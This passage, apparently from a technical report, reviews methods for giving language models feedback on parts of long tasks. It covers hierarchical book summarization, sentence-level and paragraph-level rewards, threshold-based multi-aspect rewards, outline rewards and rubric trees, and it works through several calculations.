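| 0 | A passage of about 600 tokens | About 200 | 128 |
| 1 | 10–13 summaries from level 0 | About 20 | 192 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | About 3 | 384 |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | 1 | 384 |

At level 0, raters saw a passage and compared two summaries of it. At higher levels, they compared two summaries of the same set of lower-level summaries. They could also see earlier summaries from the same level to follow the story so far.

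Raters had to treat the text they were given as true, even when it was a summary written by the language model. Unlike the raters in Yan and Lipton's model, they did not have to imagine the parts.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the model had only the passage and mistakenly reported a marriage proposal. If one summary at the next level mentions the proposal and another leaves it out, a rater who trusts the lower summaries should prefer the first, because a proposal matters to the plot. Training would then reward the model for repeating the mistake in the higher-level summary.

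Every comparison in this project was what this report calls part-level. Both summaries in a pair came from the same inputs, and no one compared different ways of dividing the book. Because the plan for dividing the book was fixed, the project tests how much part-level comparisons alone can improve a system on a long task.

### Training from the bottom up

The same model wrote the summaries at every level. Wu and colleagues first trained it on human-written summaries, then fitted a reward model to raters' comparisons and trained the summarizer to score well on it. They began with the opening passages of books, then added the task of combining the summaries of those passages, and moved on to the whole tree of summaries once the results looked reasonable.

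This order matters because raters at the next level read the lower summaries. Raters agreed less often when those summaries were less coherent. The researchers noticed that more training on passages generally led to better-rated summaries at level 1, although they did not measure this systematically. Hier-REGIME trains the parts first for a similar reason, but it then freezes them. Each round of training changed the summarization model at every level, so the lower summaries it produced no longer matched those it had trained on.

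The model received a separate reward for each summary, and no reward passed between levels. If a detail in chapter 2 solved the mystery in chapter 20, the model therefore got no extra reward for having kept that detail in the earlier summary.

Dividing the task saved raters much time. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took another hour. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, and comparing summaries of it took another 1.5. Raters usually compared three summaries of the same passage, which brought the average to 1.8 minutes per comparison.

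Collecting comparisons was also more efficient than collecting more written summaries. On the opening passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons significantly outperformed one trained on 20,000 written summaries, and each comparison took about a third as long to collect as a summary.

### How good the book summaries were

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recently for GPT-3 to have trained on them. Two raters read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Reading a book and writing a summary took each rater 13 hours, for a total of more than 1,000 hours. Raters of the same book agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model summaries were better.

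Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got those scores too, but were significantly better on average. Summaries of whole books scored well below summaries from any single step in the tree, because they contained mistakes from every level.

Raters complained most often that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong people. Many summaries read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Such omissions can happen even when every summarizing step is reasonable, because a theme that runs through the book may never be important enough in any one passage to appear in that passage's summary.

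Feedback from higher in the tree did not clearly help. A model trained only on the first merge and its passages did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree. The last and most heavily trained version of the largest full-tree model was noticeably worse than the version before it. Wu and colleagues suggested several explanations, including poor summaries lower in the tree and a bad mix of training tasks, and could not rule out a bug. The result suggests that skills learned on passages carry over well to larger tasks, but it gives little support for the extra comparisons at the top.

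The project did not train a model on comparisons of whole-book summaries, which would have been very expensive. Its results therefore show that training by parts can work, but not how it compares with training on whole-book comparisons.

### Putting the source back

Wu and colleagues considered letting raters consult the original book when the lower summaries were confusing or contradictory, but decided against it partly because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. By 2024, Llama 3.1 could read 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemini reportedly up to 2 million, enough for most novels. Models therefore have less need to divide a book, but a person still takes about 12 hours to read one.

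In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) gave the model some of the original text each time it merged summaries. One version replaced the lower-level summaries with passages from the source, and another gave the model both. They tested Llama 3.1 on 151 sets of court documents and 194 books, all longer than 100,000 tokens.

A version that used the source scored higher than plain merging on nearly every automatic measure. With the smaller model, replacing summaries with source passages raised one measure of accuracy on books by about 10 points. That measure checks the summary against the source, so it may give higher scores to summaries that stay close to the original wording. Keeping the summaries and adding important source sentences gave the best results most often. The researchers prompted existing models without further training, so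 their results concern the errors that accumulate during merging, not what models can learn from raters' comparisons.

### Marking sentences and qualities

Developers can also make feedback more detailed by marking faults in a finished answer. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had raters mark irrelevant or repetitive phrases, sentences with unsupported facts, and answers that left something out. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. During training, a phrase or sentence received +1 if the relevant reward model detected no error in it and −1 if the model detected one.

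The rater reads the whole answer and marks pieces of it, whereas feedback on sub-tasks compares two attempts at the same piece. Marking saves no reading time, and both it and ordinary comparisons took about six minutes per question. But its advantage over part-level comparisons is that it scores different sentences on a common scale, because an unsupported fact counts as an error in any sentence.

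The model-written answers were short, averaging about 100 tokens. Raters preferred the model trained on detailed feedback on 30.5% of 200 questions and the one trained on ordinary preferences on 24.5%, with the rest tied. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The model trained on detailed feedback had a clearer advantage in completeness, winning 19.5% of comparisons and losing 9.5%.

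Narrower questions also produced a more accurate reward model. The completeness model predicted the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the model trained on overall preferences. But the experiment changed the type of label, the number of reward models and the location of the rewards at once, so we can't tell which change helped.

An experiment on toxic language in the same study isolates the location of the reward. A classifier scored text from 0 for harmless to 1 for toxic. One version of the training gave a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other gave each sentence a reward equal to the toxicity before it minus the toxicity after it. Suppose the text starts at 0:

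| Sentence | Toxicity of the text so far | Reward for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.1 |

The sentence rewards add up to −0.5, while the single reward would be 0.5. For any text with the same starting point, the two totals differ by 1, so both methods rank those texts in the same order. The only information the sentence rewards add is that sentence 2 caused most of the damage.

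Training with a reward for each sentence reduced toxicity more than training with a single reward, and in fewer steps. Wu, Hu and colleagues generated four texts for each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. These scores averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with a single reward and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. However, the texts were at most 48 tokens long, and no person had to supply the extra scores.

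Scores for different aspects can reward conflicting behavior. When the researchers removed the reward for relevance in the question-answering task, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens as the model copied material from its sources. Leike and colleagues anticipated this problem when they warned that a list of aspects has to be complete.

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALARM*, tried to control such trade-offs by putting an overall score first. Their rewards are hierarchical, but the hierarchy consists of an overall score and an aspect of the same answer, not a plan and its parts. Leaving out a weight on the overall score, the rule for question answering is:

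reward = h, if h is below 0.6

reward = h + f, otherwise

Here h is the overall score on a standardised scale and f is a positive score for factual accuracy. An answer with h = 0.5 falls below the threshold and gets no credit for accuracy, however accurate it is. An answer with h = 0.7 and f = 0.4 clears the threshold and gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. About 30% of sampled answers cleared it.

GPT-3.5 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained on the overall score alone in 59.1% of decided comparisons. The comparison with a model trained on the sum of both scores, without a threshold, isolates the effect of the hierarchy. The win rate there was 54.0%, varying by 5.9 points across three runs. Against a model trained only on accuracy, it was 49.2%. In machine translation, the threshold version won 52.0% of its comparisons with the simple sum. Any benefit from the threshold itself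 was therefore small, and a language model rather than a person judged it.

### Rewards for paragraphs

Developers have had promising results in mathematics with process supervision, which scores each step of a solution. Steps in a calculation often have fairly explicit standards of correctness, but paragraphs in an essay don't, because many different versions can be equally good.

Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, adapted the idea to long reports. The model receives a question, an outline and the report so far, and writes eight versions of the next paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each version from 0 to 5 on how well it fits the outline, follows from the earlier text and addresses the question. The paragraph's score is the average of the three. Training then reinforces versions that beat the others in the group, using

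advantage = (score − average for the group) / standard deviation of the group

The researchers compared this with the usual method, which gives the whole document one score. If a report has five strong paragraphs and one bad one but still scores above average, training on that score reinforces all six. With a score for each paragraph, training can discourage the bad one without penalising the others.

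The overall benchmark score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 35.85 before training to 38.84 after. In a direct test of whether scoring parts helps a model learn to write long reports, paragraph rewards also beat whole-document rewards when both used the same training algorithm and a comparable budget.

The study is less informative about human feedback. Gemini supplied the training scores and also graded the final reports, so some of the improvement may be specific to Gemini's grading. The methods ranked in the same order when a Qwen model graded the reports, which makes this less worrying, but people might still rank them differently.

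The method also doesn't account for how valuable each paragraph is compared with others in the outline. If each paragraph had only two drafts, drafts scoring 4.5 and 3.5 would get advantages of +1 and −1, and so would drafts of another paragraph scoring 2.5 and 1.5. Subtracting the group average removes the constant shared by all drafts of a paragraph, as part-level comparisons do. This is harmless here because the outline is fixed.

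Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the difference. Two drafts scoring 3.6 and 3.5 would get +1 and −1 as well, so training would push just as hard when one draft was only slightly better.

One advantage of scoring the whole report is that the score can reward a good opening for making later paragraphs easier to write. The paragraph rewards in Xu and colleagues' method give the opening no credit for this, because their coherence score considers only how each paragraph fits with the text before it.

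Xu and colleagues argue that random noise is not the only problem with whole-document training. To test this, they scored paragraphs but trained on the document's total score, and used a larger group of samples to reduce the noise. Paragraph-level training still did better. But they also calculate that the noise grows with the number of paragraphs, or with the square of that number if the paragraphs' scores rise and fall together. The larger group may not have removed all the noise, so noise could still explain some of the difference.

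### Rewards for outlines and revisions

Some long-form writing systems plan their work but get no separate reward for the plan. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), for example, prompts the model to work out the structure, style and audience before it writes. According to *Writer-R1* (2026), that system rewards quality, length and formatting. A good plan therefore raises the reward only if it leads to better text.

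*OUTLINEFORGE* (2026) argues for training scientific writing at several levels. Writing a paper takes a very long series of decisions, and a reward that comes only at the end gives little information about which ones were good. Paragraph rewards address the same problem, but the levels in *OUTLINEFORGE* include planning.

*Internalizing Academic Writing Workflows for Introduction Generation via Struct-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) describes a method for writing the introductions to academic papers that scores the outline separately. The model writes a draft and then a revision, and each structural unit of both gets its own reward. Another reward compares the whole introduction with a reference text.

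No rater compares the outlines. Software checks how closely the sentences of each outline match the reference in meaning, and whether there are about as many of them:

length score = 1 − |sentences written − sentences in the reference| / sentences in the reference

If the reference outline has five sentences and the model writes four, the length score is 0.8. These scores are consistent and easy to compute, but an original outline could lose points for differing from the reference even if it would persuade readers better.

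*R2-Write* (2026) rewards revision instead. One language model finds the passages in another model's reasoning that identify a problem and propose a solution. The training reward combines the average score for these reflections with a score for the final text, which a model assigns by comparing pairs of texts. Averaging means the model being trained can't raise its reward just by adding reflections, as it could with the summed scores in Mai and colleagues' proposal.

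Better outlines don't necessarily lead to better text on every measure. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026) compared several systems that plan before writing with one that doesn't. A system called SuperWriter produced the best outlines overall. When each system wrote a single piece, SuperWriter also came first on one set of criteria, with 6.83 points. On another set, its score of 6.94 was 0.23 points behind that of the system that didn't plan.

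The system without a plan also ranked first for clarity and coherence on the second set. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between pieces. The systems differ in other ways besides their outlines, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of planning.

Essays and reports rarely have a fixed specification, so developers also have to decide what to score. *Writer-R1* generates a rubric, a list of criteria with descriptions of different levels of performance, and uses it to calculate training rewards. This makes the standard more explicit than a single overall score does. But the rubric still divides the judgement by quality rather than by section, unless its criteria refer to particular sections.

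### Grading against a tree of requirements

A rubric can also follow the parts of a task. In *How Far Are We?*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such rubrics for 97 problems from a Chinese mathematical modelling contest for postgraduates. A language model divided each problem into sub-tasks, and experts corrected the division. The model then drafted criteria for each sub-task, covering seven stages of work from identifying the problem to analysing the results, and experts checked the criteria.

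Medal-winning students and an AI grader scored AI-written reports against the same criteria. Their agreement on each report's combined score was 0.673, where 1 is perfect agreement. With a rubric of broader headings, such as modelling rigour and practicality, agreement was only 0.012.

The comparison is biased towards the detailed rubric. The students used its criteria, so agreement shows that the grader applied the checklist much as they did, not that the checklist covers everything an expert would care about. The measure also penalises a grader for being consistently generous. With the general rubric, the grader gave most reports between 6.5 and 8.5 out of 10, so it might have ranked them better than the agreement of 0.012 suggests.

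In the detailed scores, the language models came close to experts at understanding and framing the problems, but they scored about 4 to 6 out of 10 for making assumptions, building models and solving them, and usually 2 to 3 for code and checking results. A rater who saw only the early stages and assumed the rest was done perfectly would have badly overrated these reports.

To turn many such scores into one, a grader can arrange the requirements in a tree and take a weighted average at each branch. Suppose a developer grades the program that totals a shop's monthly sales, giving each requirement a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails:

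| Branch | Weight of branch | Requirements, with weights and scores | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the records | 1 | Loads every record (1): 1 | 1 |
| Remove duplicates | 2 | Exact duplicates (1): 1; different capitals (1): 0 | 1/2 |
| Report totals | 3 | Correct totals (2): 0; readable layout (1): 1 | 1/3 |

The program's score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/3) / (1 + 2 + 3) = 3/6 = 0.5

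The program gets half marks even though its wrong totals make it useless to the shop. The separate scores show the failure, but averaging them lets a readable layout partly make up for it. Liu and colleagues say that strengths in one part of a report can't offset weaknesses in another in their framework. This is true of the separate scores, but not necessarily of the single score they calculate for each report.

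Changing the weights would only reduce the problem. If correct totals are essential, the developer can require them before giving credit for anything else, much as *ALARM* requires a good overall score before it rewards accuracy.
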